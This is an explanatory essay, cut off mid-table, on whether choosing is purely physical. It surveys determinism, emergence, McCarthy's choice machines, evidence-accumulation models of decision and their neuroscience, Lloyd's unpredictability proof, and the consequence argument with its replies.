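# Does choosing require more than physical processes?

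## What is being asked when we ask whether choosing is purely physical?

An agent makes a choice when it settles which of several options to take. An agent is a system, such as a person ordering lunch, that acts towards goals based on how it represents its situation. People make choices, and they also consist of matter that follows physical laws. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how those two facts fit together. Materialists hold that choosing is something a suitably organised physical system does. Their opponents think it requires something more, such as a non-physical mind or a causal power that does not follow from the laws governing particles. Some have also long suspected that the conscious experience of choosing, whatever produces it, has no effect on what anyone does.

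In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List gives the example of having had tea rather than coffee one morning. Suppose a woman does the same. We could describe her choice by giving her reasons. Yesterday's coffee kept her awake and she wants something milder, so she reaches for the teapot. We could also describe the physical mechanism without mentioning any reasons. Light reaches her retinas, signals pass through several regions of her brain, motor neurons fire, and the muscles of her arm contract.

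The descriptions seem to compete because each looks like a complete explanation of why her hand went to the teapot. If the firing of the neurons was enough to move her hand, her reasons seem to have contributed nothing. And if earlier physical states were enough to make the neurons fire, coffee seems never to have been a real possibility.

We often accept two explanations of one event, though. Her kettle clicks off because the water is boiling, and also because fast-moving molecules have heated a metal strip until it bent. Much of the dispute over choosing is about whether reasons relate to neurons roughly as boiling relates to molecules, or whether something about reasons, freedom or experience makes the comparison fail.

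### Four questions that people run together

We can ask whether the woman chose tea, whether she chose freely, whether she is morally responsible for her choice, and whether her choosing was conscious. These are separate questions, and the answer can be yes to some and no to others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a person can consistently believe that we have free will and that nobody is ever morally responsible, or believe the reverse, because views about responsibility depend largely on ethics. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests that great apes plausibly choose freely without being morally responsible, since they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. He also separates freedom from consciousness. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing,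 could still have goals, options and control over its actions, while a creature that did nothing except undergo experiences would be conscious without making choices. List describes this separation as the mainstream approach, though some researchers, including Giulio Tononi and colleagues, connect free will with consciousness.

Most free-will sceptics deny that choices are free, or that choosers are responsible, but not that people choose. Hard determinists argue that we lack free will because the past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, including our choices. Galen Strawson argues that free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. Derk Pereboom puts the issue in terms of moral responsibility. None of them needs to deny that the woman in the kitchen chose tea. The clearest exceptions are eliminativists such as Patricia and Paul Churchland,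 who expect neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. If there are no beliefs or desires, it is hard to see how anyone could be choosing.

The distinction between choosing and choosing freely is not entirely clear. According to List, some sceptics hold that a so-called free choice is no more under our control than a reflex, and a reflex is not a choice. Helen Steward argues that the idea of agency requires some indeterminism. If she is right, determinism would threaten choosing itself as well as its freedom. Much depends on whether something must really be open to the agent to count as an option, or whether it is enough that she considers it and would take it if she preferred it.

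### Physicalism, determinism and causal closure

Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including minds, is either physical or wholly fixed by the physical facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism (2015), physicalists accept that biological, psychological and social things exist, but insist that these are physical or depend on the physical in this way. On this view, a copy of the kitchen that was exact to the last particle would also contain a woman who wants tea.

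Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. On an idealised billiard table, for example, given the positions and speeds of the balls and the laws of motion, there is only one way the next ten seconds can go. Determinism does not imply that anybody could work out in advance what will happen. It also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, because a cause might only make its effect probable.

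Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and determinism, the view that everything was settled beforehand, are independent theses, though people often treat them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism points out that determinism could be true and physicalism false in a world where non-physical minds obeyed strict deterministic laws. There could also be a world, perhaps ours, in which everything is physical but some of the laws are merely probabilistic. List illustrates this second possibility with a photon that has a 50 per cent chance of passing through a semi-transparent mirror. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the whole previous history of the universe does not settle whether it will pass through. Other interpretations posit hidden variables that do settle it, and the question remains open in physics. Someone who proved that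 the choice of tea is a brain process would therefore still have to show whether anything determined that process, and could not use a proof of determinism to show that the chooser is a brain.

Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. We can trace the movement of the woman's hand back to her muscles, then to her motor nerves, then to her cortex. If closure holds, we never have to look outside the physical world for a sufficient cause. The photon is not a counterexample, since its passing through the mirror may have no sufficient cause of any kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* links the wide acceptance of closure to two developments: physiologists found no mental influence on the brain or body, and biologists gave up the idea of special vital forces. This history is strong evidence for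 closure, but it doesn't prove that no gap exists.

One can accept closure and reject physicalism by giving up the idea that mental events, or conscious experiences in particular, cause anything. This view, called epiphenomenalism, still holds that physical events cause them. Thomas Henry Huxley, who defended the view in 1874, compared the mind to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to drive the engine.

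### Levels and emergence

The two descriptions of the woman's choice differ in their level of detail. A micro-level description is fine-grained and refers to particles, neurons or logic gates. A macro-level description of the same system is coarse-grained, and for a person it refers to beliefs, goals and actions. Temperature is a standard example of a macro-level property, because very many arrangements of molecules have the same average kinetic energy and therefore the same temperature. List thinks it plausible that mental states work similarly, so that different patterns of neurons could all realise the state of wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen.

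Philosophers call the relation between such levels supervenience, which means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower one. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism takes from David Lewis, is a picture made of dots. The picture as a whole may be symmetrical or cluttered, and its symmetry cannot change unless a dot changes. Many different arrangements of dots are symmetrical, however, so the dependence runs only one way.

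"Emergence" is a more ambiguous word. George Henry Lewes coined it in 1875, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* gives a rough general definition of an emergent property as a novel property that arises when a system reaches a certain complexity and that is distinct from the properties of the system's parts. This definition covers two very different claims.

A property is weakly emergent if no part has it alone but it follows from how the parts are organised. A traffic jam is weakly emergent because no single car is a jam, but the jam follows from where all the cars are and how their drivers brake. A property is strongly emergent if it brings causal powers that the laws governing the parts do not fix. C. D. Broad's demanding 1925 test for this kind of autonomy was that nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of the whole, even in theory, from the most complete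 knowledge of its parts in isolation. Universally accepted examples of strong emergence are hard to find. A hypothetical one is a brain in which a person's deciding made some neurons fire differently than they would have under the laws governing their molecules. That would also breach causal closure, unless the new power counts as physical.

List's view is much closer to weak emergence than to strong emergence, though it can sound like the strong claim because he calls free will emergent and irreducible. He holds that free will supervenes on physical processes, and by "irreducible" he means that a purely physical description would not explain what people do. He points out that unemployment is real even though it appears nowhere in quantum mechanics.

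### Three conditions and three challenges

List's account of free will is a convenient way to organise the dispute. In the 2025 version, free will requires three things, and sceptics challenge each with a different argument.

- Intentional agency: the system can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The challenge, which List calls radical materialism, is that physics contains no beliefs, desires or purposes, so that talk of agents is a leftover from folk psychology.
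- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that the system could take. The challenge is determinism, which seems to leave only one.
- Causal control: the system's intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions, meaning that, in similar circumstances, the action occurs when the state is there and does not occur when it is absent. The challenge is epiphenomenalism. Its supporters draw on Jaegwon Kim's argument that a sufficient physical cause leaves no work for a mental one, and on Benjamin Libet's experiments on brain activity before voluntary movements.

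List takes the three conditions to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for free will. Free will is more than this inquiry needs, but each condition also bears on choosing itself. If there are no agents, nobody settles anything. If only one thing could ever happen, it is unclear what there was to settle. If an agent's beliefs and goals make no difference to the action, something else settled it.

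List's definition is one of several. Harry Frankfurt, and Daniel Dennett in some of his writings, drop the requirement of alternative possibilities. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other, but whom we still regard as having acted freely because the act was fully his own. List replies that Luther could have recanted and was simply not prepared to abandon his values. Some compatibilists (philosophers who think that free choice and determinism can both be true) keep the requirement but reinterpret it, so that "she could have had coffee" means that she would have had coffee if she had tried to. Many traditional libertarians, who think that free choice exists and requires determinism to be false, have required the agent to be an uncaused cause of changes in the world. List's three conditions are less demanding than this requirement and more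 demanding than Frankfurt's view, so someone who rejects his conclusions may be rejecting his definition.

### Who holds what

Materialists disagree about how mental states relate to physical states. A reductive materialist identifies each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. A non-reductive materialist accepts that the physical facts determine all the mental facts, but denies that mental and physical kinds match one to one. The dualist in the table below is the traditional sort, who believes that a non-physical mind acts on the body.

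| Position | What the choice of tea is | What moves the hand | Was the choice free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductive materialist | A process in the brain | That process, which is the choice | Left open |
| Non-reductive materialist | A macro-level state that many brain processes could realise | The choice, through whichever process realises it | Left open |
| Strong emergentist | The exercise of a new power of the organised whole | The whole person, in ways the laws of the parts do not fix | Usually yes |
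| Dualist | An act of a non-physical mind | The mind, acting on the brain | Usually yes, though a non-physical mind could also obey deterministic laws |
| Epiphenomenalist | A brain process with an experience as its by-product | The brain process alone | Disputed, since the experience does nothing |
| Free-will sceptic | Any of the above | Any of the above | No |

The rows overlap. Huxley was an epiphenomenalist because he combined a dualist view of the mind with a mechanistic view of the body, and a sceptic about free will can hold any view about what minds are made of.

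For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey in late 2020, and 1,785 completed it. On free will, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will; 11.4 per cent gave some other answer. On the mind, 51.9 per cent favoured physicalism and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism. Opinion on free will had changed little since the first survey. Among comparable departments, support for compatibilism was 59.1 per cent in 2009 and 62.8 per cent in 2020 (PhilPapers, *Free will*). Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and most of those who did work in the English-speaking analytic tradition, so these are rough figures for one profession.

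The raw counts still suggest that these questions are separate. Bourget and Chalmers recorded 556 non-physicalists and only 331 libertarians, so at least 225 people who think the mind is not physical did not endorse the libertarian view of freedom. While 197 respondents denied free will, only 28 said that propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, do not exist (3.5 per cent of a smaller group who answered that question).

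## How can a mechanism select one option from several?

If choosing tea is a brain process, a materialist should be able to say what kind of process it is and how it differs from a process like digestion. The usual answer has four stages. The woman represents her options, tea and coffee. She predicts what each might lead to, such as a mild drink or another bad night. She evaluates those outcomes by what she wants. Finally, the better evaluation of tea causes her to reach for the teapot.

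*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a similar list as a minimal standard for agents and describes the prediction stage in more detail. The agent copies its model of the world for each possible action and represents itself performing that action in the copy. It then estimates the probability of each outcome and averages the outcomes' values, weighted by probability, to get the action's expected utility. The agent reliably, though not infallibly, performs the action with the highest expected utility. A machine can do all of this, although people seldom calculate so neatly.

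### A fixed process that compares several futures

The computer scientist John McCarthy described what may be the simplest such mechanism in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). One part computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another picks the most preferred action and does it. In his example, "greedy John" can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million, and he prefers any situation in which he is richer.

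The list of actions and results does not determine what John will do, so McCarthy calls it a non-deterministic theory, one in which time branches. Once we add the rule that John does whatever leads to the situation he prefers, the only possible outcome is that he takes the $2 million. The process as a whole is deterministic, although it uses the branching theory to reach its result.

John compares representations of the two futures. Both representations exist, even if he was always going to take the larger sum and the future with $1 million never existed. McCarthy adds that these are rough sketches of situations rather than complete states of the world. He calls this free will, but it is closer to what choosing means in this report, since he leaves out praise, blame and any awareness of being free.

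We might still ask what justifies including the $1 million action in the mechanism's list of things it can do. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) proposes an answer. It models the world as a network of simple machines that send signals to one another. To find out what one machine can bring about, we disconnect its outgoing wires and feed in signals ourselves. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those wires would produce it, regardless of which signals the machine would actually have sent.

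They give a simple example. A counter starts at 0. A machine called the sender adds 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the counter reads 0, 2, 3, 4 and never reads 1. The sender can still set the counter to 1, because the counter would have read 1 if the sender had added 1 at the first step. A second machine connected to the same counter can only add to the sender's 2, so it cannot set the counter to 1.

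Whether a person can do something depends on where we cut the wires. If we cut at her joints, we have to say that she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry her over it. Cutting at the nerves that lead to her muscles takes the muscles' weakness into account, so she can't. McCarthy and Hayes accept that no single sense of "can" is best, but they think this general notion is roughly right for a machine that decides by reasoning. Such a machine has not yet computed what it will do, and its output depends on the reasoning it is about to carry out, so it is right to treat every possible output as available.

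Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that a planning program has to label its own basic actions as reachable and derive everything else it can do from them. If it labelled only the action it would eventually take, it would have nothing to search through. This explains why a deterministic system would need the idea of alternatives, but it doesn't settle whether those alternatives are real enough for freedom.

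### Choice machines and lookup tables

Many mechanisms produce suitable behaviour without comparing possible outcomes. Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, calls these situation-action machines and contrasts them with choice machines. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason magazine, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares a situation-action machine to someone who carries a list of rules in his wallet. When a decision comes up, he finds the matching rule and obeys it without knowing why it is there. A choice machine predicts the outcome of each action it is considering and selects one by the value it assigns to each outcome.

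Suppose a chess program compares three moves by following each a few turns ahead and scoring the position it reaches: 0.2 for moving the knight, 0.5 for the bishop and 0.4 for the queen. It moves the bishop because that move has the highest score. Now suppose a rule changes, so that the bishop move no longer wins a piece two turns later. Once the program's model of the game includes the new rule, the bishop's score falls to 0.1, and the program moves the queen from the same starting position.

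Suppose someone has recorded the program's move in every position it ever played in a lookup table. Until the rule changed, the table and the program would have given the same moves in those positions. After the change, the table still gives the bishop move, because it contains no information about what that move was supposed to achieve, and someone would have to rewrite the entry by hand.

A determined critic could give the table extra entries for every possible change of rule, and its behaviour would match the program's again. McCarthy accepts this. His criterion concerns a system's internal structure and not only its behaviour. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a table can play it exactly as a move-comparing program would, and Ken Thompson built tables of this kind for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. On McCarthy's account the tables do not choose, however well they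 play. (Whether the program that compares moves deserves to be called a chooser is a further question.)

Human behaviour shows the same division. When something flies at a man's face, he blinks without comparing anything. If he considers whether a short cut through some bushes is worth the risk of a scratched eye, he is choosing. McCarthy points out that practice often replaces such comparisons with automatic reactions, which are faster. A learner driver thinks about when to brake, but an experienced driver does it automatically, so by this standard people make fewer choices in a day than they might suppose.

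McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour involved comparing consequences, and he suggested a way to test apes. The ape pushes a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or to the right. The prize bounces off six visible baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, one could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. Memorising past successes would not help with new arrangements, although the ape might conceivably have found a simpler rule that works.

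Drescher argues in his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* that a predetermined choice can still be a choice. He imagines an agent in a simulated world that runs on a deterministic program, with fruit on one side of the agent and a cliff on the other. The agent works out what would happen if it went each way, and goes towards the fruit. The program already determined that it would not fall, but it avoided falling because it worked out where the other direction led. An agent that didn't work out the consequences because the future was already fixed would do worse.

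Drescher's book *Good and Real* compares choosing to the working of a motor, in a passage quoted in Tom Clark's 2006 review. Nobody denies that a motor exerted force just because its turning was predetermined. Drescher argues that choosing is also a mechanical process, and that predetermination does not show that no choice took place.

This seems right about selection. The comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks that choosing requires more than selection, because they can agree about what motors do and still think that choosers do something more. Drescher also concedes that he has no complete theory of what "would" be the case if an agent did something that it will not do. McCarthy and Hayes's disconnected wires give one account. Drescher mentions others by David Lewis and Judea Pearl, but is not convinced that they are the right ones for making choices.

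### How a brain could settle on one option

Psychologists and neuroscientists often model a choice between two options as evidence accumulation. A running total of the evidence drifts up and down until it reaches one of two bounds, and the bound it reaches determines which option is chosen. Neurons are noisy and evidence arrives bit by bit, so a brain is unlikely to store an exact score for each option and pick the largest.

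Call the running total x. It starts at a/2, halfway between a lower bound at 0 and an upper bound at a, and in each brief moment it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average push that the evidence gives towards the upper bound. The term dW is a small random nudge, as likely to be down as up, and s sets the size of the nudges. If the upper bound stands for the correct option, the probability of ending there and the average time taken are

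accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) tanh(va/2s²)

The accuracy formula comes from P(x), the probability that the total finishes at the upper bound when it starts at x. P(x) must equal the average value of P after the next tiny step, which gives vP′ + (s²/2)P″ = 0. P is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound. Solving the equation with those values and setting x to a/2 gives the formula.

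The table shows some results with s = 1.

| Drift (v) | Distance between bounds (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 |

Weaker evidence makes the decision slower and less accurate. Moving the bounds further apart makes decisions slower but more accurate, which is how the model can represent caution. The random nudges do not have to be truly random, since a deterministic program that generates random-looking numbers would produce the same pattern of decisions.

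The model can also describe choices that have no correct answer. In 2010 Ian Krajbich and colleagues fitted a version of it to people's choices between snacks. The drift depended on how much each person liked the two snacks and on which one they were looking at. Aaron Schurger has applied a related model to brain activity before spontaneous movements.

Michael Shadlen and colleagues looked for the running total in the brains of monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right, and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in directing the eyes. In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Shadlen reported that these neurons' firing rate rose faster when more of the dots moved together. Just before a monkey looked at the target that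 a neuron responded to most strongly, that neuron's firing rate reached about the same level whether the motion had been strong or weak. We would expect this if the neurons' firing represented a running total that rises to a bound.

However, Leor Katz and colleagues found in 2016 that monkeys judged the motion about as well as before when a drug silenced LIP. Silencing the middle temporal area, which responds to visual motion, badly impaired their judgments. Activity in a region can evidently track a decision closely without the decision depending on that region. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen, Shadlen and colleagues reported that silencing LIP on one side of the brain did bias monkeys' choices, but that the bias faded while the region was still silent. They concluded that other areas had compensated, which would help explain why Katz and colleagues saw little effect.

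A much larger study also suggests that decisions involve many brain regions. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, published a map of activity in more than 600,000 neurons across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to show on which side of a screen a striped pattern had appeared. Signals about the pattern appeared briefly in visual areas. Activity then ramped up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the mouse's choice, and signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. These recordings cannot establish which areas cause the choice, and some of the activity probably has more to do with moving than with deciding. They do make it less likely that the decision happens in one place.

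These experiments mainly concern how a brain weighs evidence and settles on a response. A monkey can judge the dots without imagining how its response would affect its later life, so the recordings provide much less support for the materialist account's claims about predicting consequences.

### Why the outcome seems open beforehand

People usually feel that a choice is open until they have made it. A deterministic chooser would also have reason to represent its choice as open, because the system contains no result until it finishes comparing the options.

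The physicist Seth Lloyd tries to prove something stronger. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, assumes that deciders obey physical laws and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. He then argues that no general method can always predict decisions faster than the deciders make them. The argument goes like this:

1. A decider takes in a yes-or-no problem, processes it and gives an answer. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and imagine a grid with a row for each decider and a column for each problem.
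2. Give the deciders a time limit, and count silence at the end of it as a no. Every square in the grid now has an answer.
3. Suppose that some general method could work out the answer in any square within the time limit.
4. Use the method to build a contrarian. When the contrarian receives problem number 7, it works out how decider number 7 would answer that problem and gives the opposite answer. It does the same for every other number.
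5. The contrarian also finishes within the time limit, so it is one of the deciders in the grid. Say that it is number 50.
6. Give the contrarian problem number 50. It has to give the opposite of decider 50's answer, but it is decider 50. This is a contradiction, so the method cannot exist.

Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider. If there is no time limit, Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem implies that no general method can determine in every case whether a decider will reach a decision at all. Lloyd extends both arguments to deciders that can simulate themselves. He concludes that such a decider cannot in general find out what it will decide with less work than making the decision takes.

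The proof shows only that a general method of prediction must sometimes be slow. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) restates the time-limited argument in the same way. The proof does not show that any particular human decision is hard to predict. Lloyd gives the example of having lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible and then order the same dish as always. His wife knew all along what he would order. He also allows that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might predict a decision before the person knew it.

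Not knowing the result also isn't enough to make it seem open. A calculator halfway through a long division doesn't contain the answer yet, but it has no options. The planning systems also represent several actions as things they can do. Together with the fact that the result hasn't been computed yet, this gives a plausible explanation of why a choice would appear open from the inside. Lloyd thinks that people on either side of the free-will debate can accept his version of the explanation. Compatibilists can take it to vindicate a central feature of free will, and their opponents can take it to explain an illusion.

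Lloyd's "Turing test" consists of four questions that a system answers about itself. Is it a decider? Does it decide by a process that a computer could simulate? Can it model its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? Lloyd expects anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last to be inclined to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system, which allocates memory to itself as well as to other programs, meets the criteria. The test concerns belief in free will, and Lloyd says that passing it does not imply consciousness. Anyone could also cheat by building a trivial device that always gives those four answers.

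The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum reached a similar position in 2022 with their Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model of a conscious mind. According to List, they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which a deterministic machine in a deterministic world cannot have. They still argue that such a machine could "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. But they also define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, which they say any animal or machine with the right kind of brain can do. The machine's belief seems to be right only in this weaker sense.

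### Where is the chooser?

A natural objection is that this describes selection without anyone who selects. Rainwater flowing down a hillside also ends up in one channel rather than another, and a running total reaching a bound seems more like the water than like a woman making up her mind. Each stage of the process in her brain involves only signals, sums and thresholds, none of which has a desire for tea.

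Dennett replies that the chooser is the whole organised system, so we should not expect to find a chooser among its parts. If a clever homunculus inside the system made the choice, we would still have to explain how the homunculus chose. He told Reason magazine that homunculi are acceptable "as long as they're stupid". We can replace the clever one with a team of less clever ones, each of which does part of the job, and break those down again until we reach neurons, where the regress stops. On this view the self is the system's control of the whole body over time, which includes remembering its projects and resuming them after an interruption.

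Dennett thinks that a person can take responsibility for her actions because of how her brain is organised. Her brain obeys the same physical laws as the brain of someone who can't, but only she can respond to reasons and reflect on what she is doing.

The rainwater example is a good test of this reply. If someone builds a dam at the bottom of the hill, the water still enters the same channel at the top, because nothing in the water represents what lies below. The woman, by contrast, reaches for the coffee if she learns that the tea has gone stale. So she differs from the water in how she is organised. Dennett's opponents can accept this and still deny that organisation is enough for choosing. Those who believe that a person has powers beyond those of her parts can say that a team of stupid homunculi lacks those powers, however well it responds to new information.

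## Could a determined system have chosen otherwise?

In John McCarthy's example, greedy John compares two outcomes and takes the larger sum, but his comparison could only have come out one way. Many people would say he never had an alternative, only a representation of one. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this view in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

### The consequence argument

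Suppose determinism is true and the woman in the kitchen took tea this morning. A complete description of the world before anyone was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that she took tea. She had no choice about the distant past or the laws. It seems to follow that she had no choice about taking tea.

To make the last step precise, van Inwagen wrote Np for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". He used two rules.

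- Alpha: if p is necessarily true, then Np. Nobody has a choice about whether 7 + 5 = 12.
- Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether everyone will die if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether everyone will die.

Beta is often called the transfer rule because it transfers our lack of choice from one truth to another. P stands for the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, L for the laws of nature, and T for the woman's taking tea. The box □ means "necessarily" and the arrow means "if ... then".

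1. □((P and L) → T). Determinism implies this.
2. □(P → (L → T)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(P → (L → T)). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP. Nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → T). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NT. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

T could be any truth about what anybody does, so if the argument works, nobody in a deterministic world has a choice about anything. In van Inwagen's sense, having a choice about something means being able to make it otherwise. The woman could still have compared two drinks and settled on one, so the conclusion doesn't imply that she made no choice.

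Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the transfer rule in 1996. In their example, nobody tosses a coin, although somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody has a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. Likewise, nobody has a choice about its not landing tails. But somebody had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since tossing it would have ensured one or the other.

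This is a problem because Alpha and Beta together imply that if we have no choice about p and no choice about q, we have no choice about "p and q". It is necessary that if p, then if q, then p and q. Applying Alpha to that, and then Beta twice, gives the result. Alpha is hard to fault, so we have to reject Beta.

Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of Np in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). It now means, roughly, that p is true and nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, p might be false. Somebody could toss the coin, and it might then land heads, so N(the coin does not land heads) is now false. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield had offered another repair in 1998. They combined the past and the laws into a single premise, N(P and L), and used a weaker rule, which says that if Np, and p necessitates q, then Nq. The coin example doesn't refute this rule,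 because "not heads" does not by itself necessitate "neither heads nor tails".

With the rule repaired, most of the dispute is about the premises. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, combine them into a single premise, Fixity, according to which nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the past or the laws would have been different. Widerker reports in *A New Argument Against Libertarian Free Will?* that work on the consequence argument has led most philosophers to think determinism is incompatible with the freedom to act otherwise. This can be true even though a majority in the PhilPapers survey favored compatibilism, if enough compatibilists think free will doesn't require that freedom.

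### "She would have, if she had chosen to"

In *Ethics* (1912), G. E. Moore discussed the compatibilist reading of "could have" as "would have, if she had chosen to", which philosophers call the conditional analysis. This reading is compatible with determinism because, even if the past and the laws of nature fix that the woman will choose tea, she would still have reached for something else if she had chosen to. McCarthy and Hayes's test with the disconnected wires works in much the same way.

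The conditional analysis has trouble with people who are unable to choose the alternative. The textbook chapter *No Freedom* describes Colton, who has been hypnotised by Tia. He gets angry with Kabir, consciously decides to tackle him, and does so. If Colton had decided to leave Kabir alone, he would have, so on the conditional analysis he could have done otherwise. But the hypnosis was so powerful that he could not have decided otherwise. The chapter uses the case against the simpler view that people act freely whenever they do what they decided to do, but it is just as much a problem for the conditional analysis.

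In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) makes the same complaint using an agent whose obsession leaves him psychologically incapable of trying anything else. He adds a logical test, adapted from Keith Lehrer. Suppose the woman does not try to have coffee, and that she cannot have it if she does not try. It follows that she cannot have coffee, but not that she would have failed if she had tried. So "she can have coffee" and "she would succeed if she tried" do not mean the same thing.

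A defender could add that she must also have been able to choose coffee. But if that means only that she would have chosen it had she wanted it more, we can ask whether she was able to want it more, and so on without end. Some recent compatibilists appeal to dispositions instead. List objects that a pianist may be generally disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freeze at an audition. She has the general ability, but it does not enable her to play the sonata flawlessly at that audition.

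I think the conditional analysis works better as part of an account of choosing than as an account of freedom. Colton decided to tackle Kabir, and his decision caused him to act, so there is a good case that he chose to do it.

### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis accepted in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that if a determined agent had done otherwise, the past or the laws would have been different. He denied that this gives her any incredible power.

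Lewis thought that if the woman had reached for the coffee, the past would have been the same until shortly beforehand, when a few neurons would have fired in a way that the actual laws rule out. He called such an event a small miracle because it would break a law of our world, but that law would not hold in the imagined world.

He then distinguished two claims:

- She is able to break a law. Her reaching for the coffee would itself violate a law, or would cause something that did.
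- She is able to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken. The violation would come before her act, and her act would not cause it.

Lewis denied that anyone can break a law of nature, but he accepted that a person can do something such that a law would have been broken. Someone who can throw a stone through a window is able to break the window, because the throw would cause the breakage. Reaching for coffee would not cause the earlier miracle. So "nobody has a choice about the laws" is true if it means that nobody can break them, but then the conclusion about the tea does not follow. The conclusion does follow if the premise means that nobody can do anything such that a law would have been broken, but Lewis thought that premise was false.

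Helen Beebee argued in *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (2003) that Lewis cannot assume the miracle would come before the act, because in some cases the act itself would be the miracle. More often, philosophers find the second claim itself too hard to believe. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes denying the fixity of the past or the laws as a theoretical drawback that many philosophers find unacceptable. Lewis does show that the premise has two readings, and that rejecting one of them doesn't commit him to magic. But he gives an incompatibilist little reason to agree that the woman had the ability in question.

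### Deciding without an alternative

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt attacked the assumption that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and has the means to make sure Jones decides to do it. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will interfere only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

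Jones could not have done otherwise. Yet Black played no part in what happened, so it is hard to see how his presence could excuse Jones. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require alternatives, and he later tried to explain freedom by the relation between a person's desires and the desires she wants to have.

Robert Kane and others replied by asking how Black knows what Jones is going to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the decision is already determined, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is responsible. If the sign is unreliable, Jones can still decide the other way before Black acts. Frankfurt's defenders have built more elaborate cases to escape this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any succeeds.

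The case is more persuasive about choosing. Jones considers two courses of action, weighs them and settles on one, just as he would have if Black had been absent. It would be strange to say that Jones made no choice because of Black, who never intervened. List suggests separating an agent's own state from the state of the environment, so that we can ask which one removes the alternatives. Black is part of Jones's environment, whereas Colton's hypnosis affects Colton's own state.

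### Possibility at the level of agents

List wants to keep the requirement that Frankfurt drops, without reducing "could have" to "would have, if". He accepts that only one future is physically possible in a deterministic world, but denies that this leaves the agent only one possible action, because the two claims concern different levels of description.

A small model shows how this could be. Suppose two micro-states, a1 and a2, differ in the positions of a few particles. Both realise the macro-state A, in which the woman stands by the kettle with certain beliefs and desires. Under the model's laws, a1 always leads to micro-state b, in which she is reaching for the tea (macro-state B), and a2 always leads to micro-state c, in which she is reaching for the coffee (macro-state C).

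| Starting micro-state | Next micro-state | Starting macro-state | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b | A | B: tea |
| a2 | c | A | C: coffee |

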